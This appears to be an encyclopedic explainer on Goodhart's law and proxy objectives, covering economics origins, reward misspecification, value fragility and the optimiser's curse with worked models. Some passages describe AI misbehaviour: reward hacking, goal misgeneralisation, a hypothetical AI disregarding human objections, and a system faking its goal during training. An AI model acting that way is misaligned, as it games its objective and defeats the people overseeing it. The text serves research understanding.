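# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives: the microscope-and-telescope analogy for a slightly misaligned target

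## Goodhart's law, proxies and the terms of reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once someone uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. The idea has since spread to education, public administration and artificial intelligence, where developers train systems to score well on a number that only stands in for what they want. A common analogy is an instrument that points slightly off its target. How much a slight error matters depends on the strength of the optimisation and on how the measure differs from the goal.

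Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand a subject. Understanding is the true objective, V, but it is hard to observe, so the school uses exam scores as a proxy, U. Pupils who understand more usually score higher. If the head teacher starts to pay staff according to their pupils' scores, this puts optimisation pressure on the proxy, because teachers now have a reason to choose whatever raises scores. Clear explanation raises both U and V, but drilling last year's questions can also raise U, often with less effort, and may do little for V.

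### From monetary policy to a general adage

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money to try to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account evidently by Goodhart, acknowledges that the oil shock and sharp swings in interest rates explain some of this. But the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

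The Reserve Bank of Australia lists Goodhart's paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney as the first to refer to the law. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. According to the account above, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A later wording, which the biographical page *Charles Goodhart* takes from the book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, is firmer, stating that a regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it.

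In this form the law is about prediction. It does not assert that inflation ends up higher than it would have been without a target. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a case that fits the original sense. A statistician fits a scoring formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. The people being scored then alter their data, at some cost, to look better. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, each person shifts a characteristic by its weight in the formula, β, divided by a cost parameter, c, and the prediction comes out too high by β²/c. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, an applicant adds 0.5 to the characteristic and gains one point, although the applicant's real prospects have not changed. The statistician can foresee this and lower every score to match. Predictions are then as good as before, but applicants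 still bear the cost of altering their data and gain nothing from it.

The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities, and builds on a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin from the year before. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, Strathern was writing about examination performance. The complaint was still about lost information, since the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from such a degree about a particular student.

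The claim that the goal itself suffers comes from a different source, the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed a law that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

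Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes illustrate both halves of his law. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on that test. Some American police departments came under pressure to solve a larger share of recorded crimes, and a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell cites believed that some of these confessions were false. The practice made the statistic less accurate and the sentencing less just.

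Current usage mixes these meanings. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page, a reference entry on a forum with much discussion of AI alignment, defines the law as the claim that a proxy stops being a good proxy under optimisation pressure. That definition concerns only the quality of the measure, but the page's example is about what was produced. A Soviet factory graded on the number of shoes it made turned out large numbers of useless tiny ones.

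### The weak claim and the strong claim

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate the two meanings mathematically. They treat the proxy U as the true objective V plus an error. Optimising means keeping only the outcomes whose U exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Under the weak law, the correlation between U and V among the remaining outcomes shrinks to zero and further optimisation is useless, as when extra drilling in the school no longer teaches anything. In their simplest example, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Average V rises at first and then stays flat, however high U goes. Under the strong law, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm, as when drilling takes up the hours in which pupils used to learn.

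Whether the weak or the strong law applies depends largely on how often the error takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a shift from the weak regime to the strong one as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true objective. If they become common enough, the result is catastrophic, and average V falls without limit.

However, correlation alone can mislead. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes cases where the correlation vanishes while V keeps rising. This can happen because, among a few outcomes with almost the same very high U, small differences in U barely predict differences in V, even though the whole group may still have high V. The paper calls this the benign case, and its definitions track the average value of V as well as the correlation.

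| Outcome | Correlation of U and V among high-U outcomes | Average V as the threshold on U rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

"Strong" therefore has a stricter meaning in this table than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, where a negative correlation is enough. A claim that optimisation "makes things worse" also needs a baseline, because V can fall from its peak and still be well above its starting value. Overshoot is the stretch of optimisation in which U still rises while V falls from its peak. A school in overshoot would do better to drill less, but it may still teach more than a school that never looked at a score. Not optimising at all would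 have been better only if V fell below its starting value.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's wording doesn't explain the collapse, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, illustrated all four in *New paper* (2018), using height as a proxy for basketball ability.

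The regressional variant requires only an imprecise measure. Height helps in basketball, but other things matter too, so choosing the tallest candidate selects someone less skilled than their height would predict. The best player in the example is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, because selecting for high scores always favours errors that raise the score.

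Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a disorder of the pituitary gland and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the formula was always too simple but happened to fit the ordinary range. In other cases the instrument fails at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The relationship itself can also change, as the one between wind speed and height does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

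In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller has the causation backwards. A teacher who alters pupils' grades intervenes in the same way, but without misunderstanding the causation. An action can also disturb a relationship that people had understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a good map of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

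The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Once a team recruits by height, aspiring players have a reason to lie about their height. The cobra effect is another example, named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

These mechanisms often occur together, and not everyone accepts the grouping. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection is partly reasonable, because in the simple regressional model a higher score still predicts a better outcome on average, though the outcome improves by less than the score does. But the same arithmetic can produce far worse results when extreme errors are common, so the variant is still worth considering.

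### Policies, rewards and distance from the start

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible reply to a given prompt. Training adjusts the policy to make behaviour with a high total reward more likely. The reward is the proxy, U, and what the designer wants is the true objective, V. Reward misspecification means that the reward function ranks some behaviour differently from the true objective. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward but does badly on the true objective.

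For a task such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judgements. The reward model is two steps away from V, because its predictions are a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for quality.

Developers can apply a reward model without further training through best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Increasing n increases the optimisation pressure, which makes the method convenient for experiments on reward models.

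Training has no such dial, so researchers often measure its pressure by how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting policy. For each possible output x, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy, p(x), and under the starting policy, q(x). Then average over the outputs of the trained policy:

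KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is measured in nats. If the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Best-of-n sampling can be measured the same way. If no two candidates tie, its divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. A much better policy and a much worse one can have the same divergence, because it measures only how far a policy has moved from the start.

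### When the reward is right and the agent still goes wrong

Some failures that look like Goodhart's law have a different source. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It earned positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, steering competently around obstacles while accumulating negative reward.

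The reward function was correct throughout. Visiting the spheres in the right order and following the other bot had earned the same reward in training, and the agent's behaviour in the new situation fitted the second, unintended goal. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. It differs from a loss of skill, as when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck.

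A second experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that more varied training can correct a misgeneralised goal. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields for protection. After training in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes, even once the monsters were gone. Training in 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this without changing the reward. More varied training would not fix a reward that mistakenly gave points for shields. An agent with a misgeneralised goal also loses reward in the new situation, so anyone still measuring the reward can detect the problem. When the reward is misspecified, the score may keep rising while performance on the true objective falls, and further training on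 that score can widen the gap.

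## The microscope and the telescope: how a slightly wrong target is missed

A misspecified reward can start out very close to what the designer wants, but whether it stays close enough under strong optimisation depends on the kind of error. A microscope centred slightly off its specimen has an error of fixed size, which matters more as the magnification rises. If a telescope is pointed slightly off its target, the error is a fixed angle, so the miss widens with the distance to the target.

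### A fixed error under rising magnification

How much of a slide a person can see through a microscope depends on the eyepiece and on the objective, the lens nearest the specimen. Each eyepiece has a field number, which is the diameter of the part of the magnified image that the viewer can see. Leica Microsystems' *Resolved Field Number (RFN)* explains how to convert this into a distance on the slide:

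field of view = field number / magnification of the objective

With a field number of 20 mm, a microscope's view is 5 mm wide at 4x, 2 mm at 10x and 0.5 mm at 40x. Suppose the specimen sits 0.4 mm from the centre. It is easy to see at 4x and 10x, where the view extends 2.5 mm and 1 mm from the centre. At 40x the view extends only 0.25 mm, so the specimen is outside it. The room for error shrinks as magnification increases, and above 25x it is less than 0.4 mm.

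Selecting outcomes by a proxy score narrows the options in a similar way. Suppose a school ranks 1,000 possible lesson plans by the exam scores it expects from each, and the plan that would teach pupils the most comes 30th. That plan is among the 100 left if the school keeps the top 10%, but not among the ten left if it keeps the top 1%. The top 0.1% is a single plan, the one with the highest expected scores.

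OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures such selection by its KL divergence, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the fraction kept. The three cut-offs come to about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 nats, so each tenfold narrowing adds the same amount of optimisation. Switching from the 4x objective to the 40x one leaves 1% of the original area in view, which corresponds to 4.6 nats.

However, lesson plans differ by degree, unlike a specimen, which is either in view or not. The ten remaining plans may be almost as effective as the one the school discarded. Losing the best option does serious damage only if the others are much worse, and the school cannot tell from the proxy ranking whether they are.

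To avoid this problem, Nikon's user guide *Observing* recommends finding the specimen at 4x or 10x and centring the point of interest before raising the magnification. It also warns against switching directly from 4x to 60x or 100x. The routine works because an off-centre specimen is still visible at low power, so the user can correct the error. A designer can do the same only with some way of checking the true objective, V, before optimising the proxy, U, any harder.

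### A fixed angle over a growing distance

A telescope that points one arcminute (one sixtieth of a degree) off its target misses by 0.29 m at a distance of 1 km. The Moon is 384,400 km away on average, according to NASA, and at that distance the telescope misses by about 112 km. The miss is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, so it grows in proportion to the distance.

Whether a miss of 112 km matters depends on the size of the target. The Moon has a radius of about 1,740 km, so a telescope meant for the centre of its disc would still point at the Moon. The error would have to reach almost 16 arcminutes before the telescope pointed at empty sky. But if the observer wanted the middle of a crater 100 km across, an error of one arcminute would point the telescope outside the crater.

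For an AI system, the distance to the target stands for how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and the target's size stands for how much departure from the goal people would tolerate. A policy that has moved only a short way in a slightly wrong direction may behave almost exactly as intended, so tests at that stage would find little wrong.

### An offset with a limited cost

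A simple model shows what a fixed error costs when value varies by degree. Let x be the hours of exam practice a school gives each week, and let the true objective be

V = 100 − (x − 10)²

Pupils learn most with ten hours of practice. The proxy, U = 100 − (x − 12)², where x is hours of practice, has the same shape as the true objective but peaks at twelve hours. The offset, the distance between the two best outcomes, is two hours.

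The school starts at x = 0, where V is zero. As it adds practice to raise U, V climbs to 75 at five hours and 100 at ten. Between ten and twelve hours, U still rises from 96 to 100, but V falls from 100 to 96. The school has no reason to add practice beyond twelve hours, so this mild overshoot lowers V by at most four points, the square of the two-hour offset. Halving the offset would cut the loss to one point.

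Two assumptions keep the loss small. The proxy has its own peak, so the movement stops there, and V is nearly flat around its peak, so a small displacement lowers V only slightly. The outcome is also better than the starting point, because twelve hours is closer to the ideal than zero. It would be worse than the start only if the proxy's peak were more than ten hours from the true one.

The same offset reduces V far more when the peak is sharper. If V were 100 − 25(x − 10)², two extra hours would reduce it by 100 points instead of four. The wiki page *Complexity of value* gives an extreme case, in which dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended friend. Here, as with the microscope at 40x, even a small error exceeds the tolerance.

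### An angle with an unlimited cost

Now suppose that outcomes vary in two directions. Each unit of movement forwards adds one unit of value, while moving sideways does harm equal to the square of the distance. The proxy rewards movement in a direction tilted by an angle θ from straight ahead. After moving a distance r in that direction, the system has gone r cos θ forwards and r sin θ sideways, so

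V = r cos θ − (r sin θ)²

The proxy score is r, which can rise for ever. At an angle of 5 degrees, the early movement is almost all useful. After ten units, the system has moved 9.96 units forwards and less than one unit sideways, and V is 9.2. But the benefit grows in proportion to the distance and the harm grows with its square, so V peaks near r = 66 and is back to zero near r = 131. Beyond that point, not optimising at all would have been better, and V keeps falling without limit.

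| Distance moved, r (also the proxy score) | V at an angle of 5° | V at an angle of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 66 | 33 | 58 |
| 131 | 0 | 98 |
| 262 | −260 | 131 |
| 525 | −1,571 | 0 |

Halving the angle to 2.5 degrees moves the peak four times as far out, to about r = 262, and makes it four times as high. More accurate aim therefore helps a lot, but V still eventually falls at any angle above zero.

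The fall depends on the harm growing faster than the benefit. Suppose instead that each unit of sideways drift did a constant amount of harm, k. Then V would be r(cos θ − k sin θ), which at 5 degrees rises indefinitely as r increases, as long as k is below about 11.4. There would be no overshoot, even though the proxy would be just as far off in direction.

The model also assumes that nobody corrects the course. If someone removed the drift after every 50 units of movement, as a microscopist re-centres a slide, the harm at 5 degrees would never exceed 19, while each stretch would add almost 50 units of forward progress. Correcting the drift again requires measuring it, which the proxy score does not do.

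The starting point also matters. With no drift at the outset, the sideways direction is already exactly right and can only get worse. *Constructing Goodhart* instead describes a nail factory that tries to make as many nails as possible, starting with a mould of random size that is as likely to be too big as too small. If the mould is producing giant, useless nails, shrinking it to make more of them also makes them more useful.

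The angle model can include such luck. If the system starts five units off to the side and the proxy pushes it back towards the middle, the peak at 5 degrees moves from 66 to about 123. If the proxy pushes it farther out, the peak moves to about 8. This suggests that a flawed proxy can do more harm to a carefully tuned system than to an untuned one, since the tuned system has fewer accidental improvements left.

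*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The angle model partly supports this. A designer who knew only that the angle was between 2.5 and 5 degrees could say only that the peak was between r = 66 and r = 262, and the proxy score would rise steadily throughout. But a designer who measured V along the way would see its gains shrink before the peak. At 5 degrees, V initially gains almost one unit for each unit of movement, but only half as much by r = 33, halfway to the peak. This warning would be less useful if V fell suddenly or if nobody could measure it reliably.

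### What counts as a slight error

Optimising a slightly wrong proxy is always safe if "slightly" means that the proxy score differs from the true value by at most ε at every possible outcome. The outcome with the highest proxy score is then at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This limit holds however hard anyone optimises.

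The angle model fails this test because the error grows. At 5 degrees, U and V differ by only 0.8 after ten units of movement, but they differ by 131 when V returns to zero. A slight error in direction becomes a large error in value, and someone who compared U with V only near the start would think the proxy was excellent.

A small error in how a target is written can also have a very large effect. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values. This is about the smallest possible edit, yet optimising the result produces the worst possible outcome. In the school model, reversing the sign would push the hours of practice further from ten for as long as the optimisation continued.

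The note also accepts that small changes usually have small effects. If the values form a smooth, bowl-shaped function, a small change in its parameters moves the best point only slightly, as in the offset model. Its writers believe that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate goals that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe under strong optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. They say that much of the mathematical work has still to be done.

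### Whether human values are fragile

Some writers on AI risk make the much stronger claim that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would destroy nearly everything of value. This claim owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. In *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, he argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

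The essay describes minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they corresponded to anything real, and so produce only the feelings. A third might make real discoveries but not value conscious experience, so there would be nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure this last case is possible.

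Yudkowsky claimed that more than one kind of omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. He left most of the supporting argument to his earlier blog posts. The examples make it plausible that some omissions would be disastrous, but they give little evidence of how common such omissions are among the errors a real system might have.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that readers easily take away the broader lesson that extreme optimisation for any slightly wrong goal tends to produce a worthless outcome. He looks for a formal argument for this and finds the closest one in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

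The argument assumes that a proxy, U, agrees fairly well with the true objective, V, across a limited range of outcomes. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where the agreement breaks down. If it breaks down completely, knowing that an outcome has the highest possible U gives no information about its V, so the best estimate of its V is the average for an outcome picked at random. A random arrangement of matter would be worth almost nothing to people, so the expected value of the optimised outcome is almost nothing too.

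Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, and says someone would need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The simple models show how much depends on that step. In the offset model, the outcome with the highest U is still worth 96 out of 100. In the angle model, the outcome eventually becomes far worse than the starting point. Neither result is equivalent to a random draw. Even zero correlation among the top-scoring outcomes would not imply a bad result, because in the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, nearly all of those outcomes are good.

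Nothing in the argument is specific to machines, so if it worked, it would apply to people too. Carlsmith makes this application using the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but farther on they split, and one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but pushed to extremes they recommend completely different worlds. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, but Carlsmith describes the extreme of the classical view as bliss and that of the negative view as nothingness.

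Taken literally, the argument implies that most people's ideal futures would be worthless to one another. Even reading a book might change someone's values enough to make their later choices worthless by their earlier standards. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and expects that many people would create a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to disaster even under extreme optimisation, and the same may be true of some differences between people and AI systems.

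In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith gives examples where fragility clearly fails, because the outcome is acceptable even though the two goals differ. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be fully satisfied with a world run by an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. An agent that places some weight on what others want can also produce a future those others find good, particularly if they need few resources to be satisfied.

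### The missing nose

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all remove an entire component of value. That is only one way for values to be slightly different, so the examples are weak evidence of what happens when every component is present but a little inaccurate. Grace argues that the same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose does not look normal. But systems trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom.

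A small calculation shows how Yudkowsky's examples and Grace's objection can both be right. Suppose the value of a future is its enjoyment multiplied by its novelty, and there are 100 units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. A system that slightly overrates enjoyment might spend 55 units on it and 45 on novelty, which gives 2,475, a loss of 1%. A system that ignores novelty spends all 100 units on enjoyment and produces a value of zero. With ten times as much effort, the first system still loses 1% and the second still produces zero.

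The disagreement is therefore largely about which errors training produces. Grace asks how far an AI system's values would be from human ones, and how close they would need to be. People already differ in their values, so a system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse on average than leaving the future to other people. Grace thinks the distance could plausibly be very small, because it shrinks with more training data. The exception is a system that only pretends during training to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything.

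The comparison with faces is weaker evidence about strong optimisation. A face generator produces typical faces, and does not search all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. When researchers run a simple search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noisy patterns that people can't recognise as anything. A system can therefore represent a concept well in ordinary cases and still give its highest scores to something absurd.

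Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear under a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. They also think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. They could be right even if human values tolerate small errors, since developers might make large ones.

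*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, an online post, illustrates the pessimistic view with a related analogy. An engineer has to destroy Jupiter with a beam fired from an underground cavern through a long tunnel. Tests at low power go well, and the engineer can predict the beam's direction at the next setting with 97% confidence. At full power the beam is slightly off, grazes the tunnel wall and destroys the Earth. Better shielding and a faster off switch do not help, because the first instant of misdirected fire is fatal.

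The post acknowledges that nothing in the story proves the analogy valid. The disaster follows from the assumption that even the smallest leak at full power is lethal, whereas a small error in the offset model loses four points out of 100. But the story adds the realistic complication that the beam's direction depends on its power, so accurate aim at low power does not guarantee accurate aim at high power. In both the offset and angle models, the error stays the same throughout.

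### Where the analogy stops

An optimiser favours outcomes that its proxy overrates, whereas a telescope's pointing error doesn't depend on what surrounds the target. According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, a more powerful optimiser searches more widely and so tends to find more of these overrated outcomes, without intending to exploit the errors. The entry adds that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the effect. Where it occurs, the error in the outcome the optimiser selects can be much larger than the proxy's average error.

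## Statistical theory: selecting on a measure also selects its errors

An optimiser can favour overrated outcomes even when its proxy is right on average. Choosing the highest score is enough to cause this, because a high score can come from a good outcome, a favourable error or both. The damage depends on how common extreme errors are and whether the errors are related to the true objective.

### From the winner's curse to Goodhart's Curse

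Suppose ten companies bid for an item that is worth $10 to each of them. Each bids its own estimate of the value. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of $2. The average bid is $10, but the highest of the ten averages about $13, so the winner overpays by about $3 on average. With 100 companies, the highest bid averages about $15. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because winning is evidence that a company bid too much, even though each company's estimate is unbiased.

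A single person comparing several options faces the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed. In one of their examples, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment does no harm here, because no other option was better. It shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their disappointment figures because of a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

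The optimiser's curse leads to bad choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About 90% of the time, one of the bad actions has the highest estimate. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore yields about −$17 on average, whereas choosing at random would yield −$5.

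Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Suppose the analyst knows that the true values average −$5 with a standard deviation of $15, and treats them as roughly normally distributed. An estimate of $12 for one of the reliable actions then becomes $11.70, and an estimate of $96 for one of the unreliable actions becomes −$2.80, so the analyst chooses correctly. If every estimate were equally reliable and the analyst expected the same value for every action, the adjustment would remove the disappointment but leave the ranking unchanged.

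The analyst can get those expectations from hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the typical size and spread of the true values from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, notes that both the 2006 paper and an overlapping article from the following year use this method. It still depends on sound assumptions. An analyst who wrongly believed that all ten estimates had a standard deviation of $2 would barely adjust the $96 and would choose the bad action. Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that a wide enough search will find any large flaw in the analyst's expectations or in the assumed reliability of the estimates.

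Yudkowsky coined the name Goodhart's Curse for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. The optimiser's curse concerns errors in an agent's estimates, while Goodhart's Curse also covers errors in the target that people have given the agent. Learning improves the agent's estimates of the target but does not bring the target closer to what people value.

In Yudkowsky's example, designers define an AI system's target in terms of human brains. At first the system has little information about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about the target and avoids actions it is unsure about. Later it scans a brain and works out exactly what the definition favours, which is giving people heroin. Objections no longer change its behaviour, because they give it no new information about the target. The definition was wrong from the start, but the system's uncertainty had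 hidden the problem.

### Why normal errors disappoint but do not defeat selection

The simplest model has U = V + X, where X is the proxy's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. To find how much of a score u is likely to be real value, consider the quantity V − bU and choose b to make it uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X), so b must be the first divided by the second. Normal variables like these are independent if they are uncorrelated, so learning the score does not change the expected value of V − bU, which stays at zero. Therefore

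E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If both variances are 1, then on average half of any score is real value and half is error. The table shows the effect of drawing more candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Average score, U, of the winner | Average true value, V, of the winner | Average V when choosing by V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
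| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The top scorer of 1,000 is worth only half its score, but it is still better than the top scorer of 100. Selecting on the proxy gives about 71% of the possible gain at every level of selection. Even if the variance of the error were nine times that of V, the top scorer of 1,000 would be worth about 1.03, well above the average of zero.

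Yudkowsky accepts this case on Arbital and credits the observation to Scott Garrabrant. Choosing the highest score remains the best strategy for someone who can see only the scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between U and V among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly. Average V meanwhile keeps rising, so the Goodhart effect is benign.

Selecting for higher scores still selects for higher value because extreme values of a normal variable are very rare. A score of 10 could consist of 5 points of value and 5 of error, or of 10 points of error and no value, but the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. Very high scores therefore almost always contain a good deal of both value and error.

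### When extreme errors are common

When error is heavy-tailed, extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, so a high score can be more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderate error combined with a moderate V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, describes how average V then rises at first as selection becomes stricter, but later falls back to its value without any selection.

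For example, suppose half of a school's possible lesson plans are worth 10 points and the other half are worth nothing. Each plan's exam score exceeds its true value by at least one point, and the chance that the error is at least x points is 1/x². The error doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. The school keeps only plans that score above some cut-off.

| Cut-off score | Share of plans kept | Average V of the plans kept |
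|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 |
| 11 | 50% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 5.05 |

At a cut-off of 11, every good plan passes, but a bad plan needs an error of 11, which has a chance of 1 in 121. This is why average V rises at first. At a cut-off of 20, a good plan needs an error of 10 and a bad one needs 20, so good plans are four times as likely to pass. At 1,000, a good plan needs an error of 990 and a bad one needs 1,000. These are almost equally likely, so passing is almost no evidence that a plan is good.

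The result would be different if large errors were rarer. If the chance of an error halved with each extra point, a good plan would be 1,024 times as likely as a bad one to pass any high cut-off, so average V would stay at 9.99 however strict the school became.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result under several conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
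- X is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when two independent errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The chance of an extreme V shrinks faster than the chance of an equally extreme X, by more than a factor proportional to the size of the extreme.

The average V among outcomes with U above a threshold then approaches V's overall average as the threshold rises. The same paper shows that heavy-tailed error can also make a penalty on KL divergence ineffective.

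They also prove a result in the other direction, in which average V rises without limit. This happens if V has no upper limit and a finite average, and the error's tail is lighter than exponential, meaning that the chance of exceeding a threshold by one more point becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding it at all. Normal and bounded errors have such tails. The result holds even if V itself is heavy-tailed.

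The "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem establishes a less severe result than its name suggests. In the lesson-plan example, a school that selects too strictly loses nearly all of its gain but does not fall below its starting average of 5. Thomas and Kwa point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that selection cannot lower average V if the error is independent. For any given size of error, the options that pass the cut-off are those with V above some level. Selection still wastes effort, and returning to the average is harmless only if an average outcome is acceptable. That is probably true of a random lesson plan but might not be true of a random plan for a powerful machine.

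El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar result by studying correlations. When V is bounded and the error follows a power law, as in the lesson-plan example, average V rises as the cut-off rises, then falls sharply and returns to its unselected average. Along the way, higher scores start to indicate worse outcomes. In the example, errors of at least x average 2x. With a cut-off of 100, a bad plan needs an error of at least 100 to pass, so the bad plans that pass score 200 on average. A good plan needs an error of only 90, so the good plans that pass have an average error of 180 and an average score of 190, which is lower than the bad plans' average.

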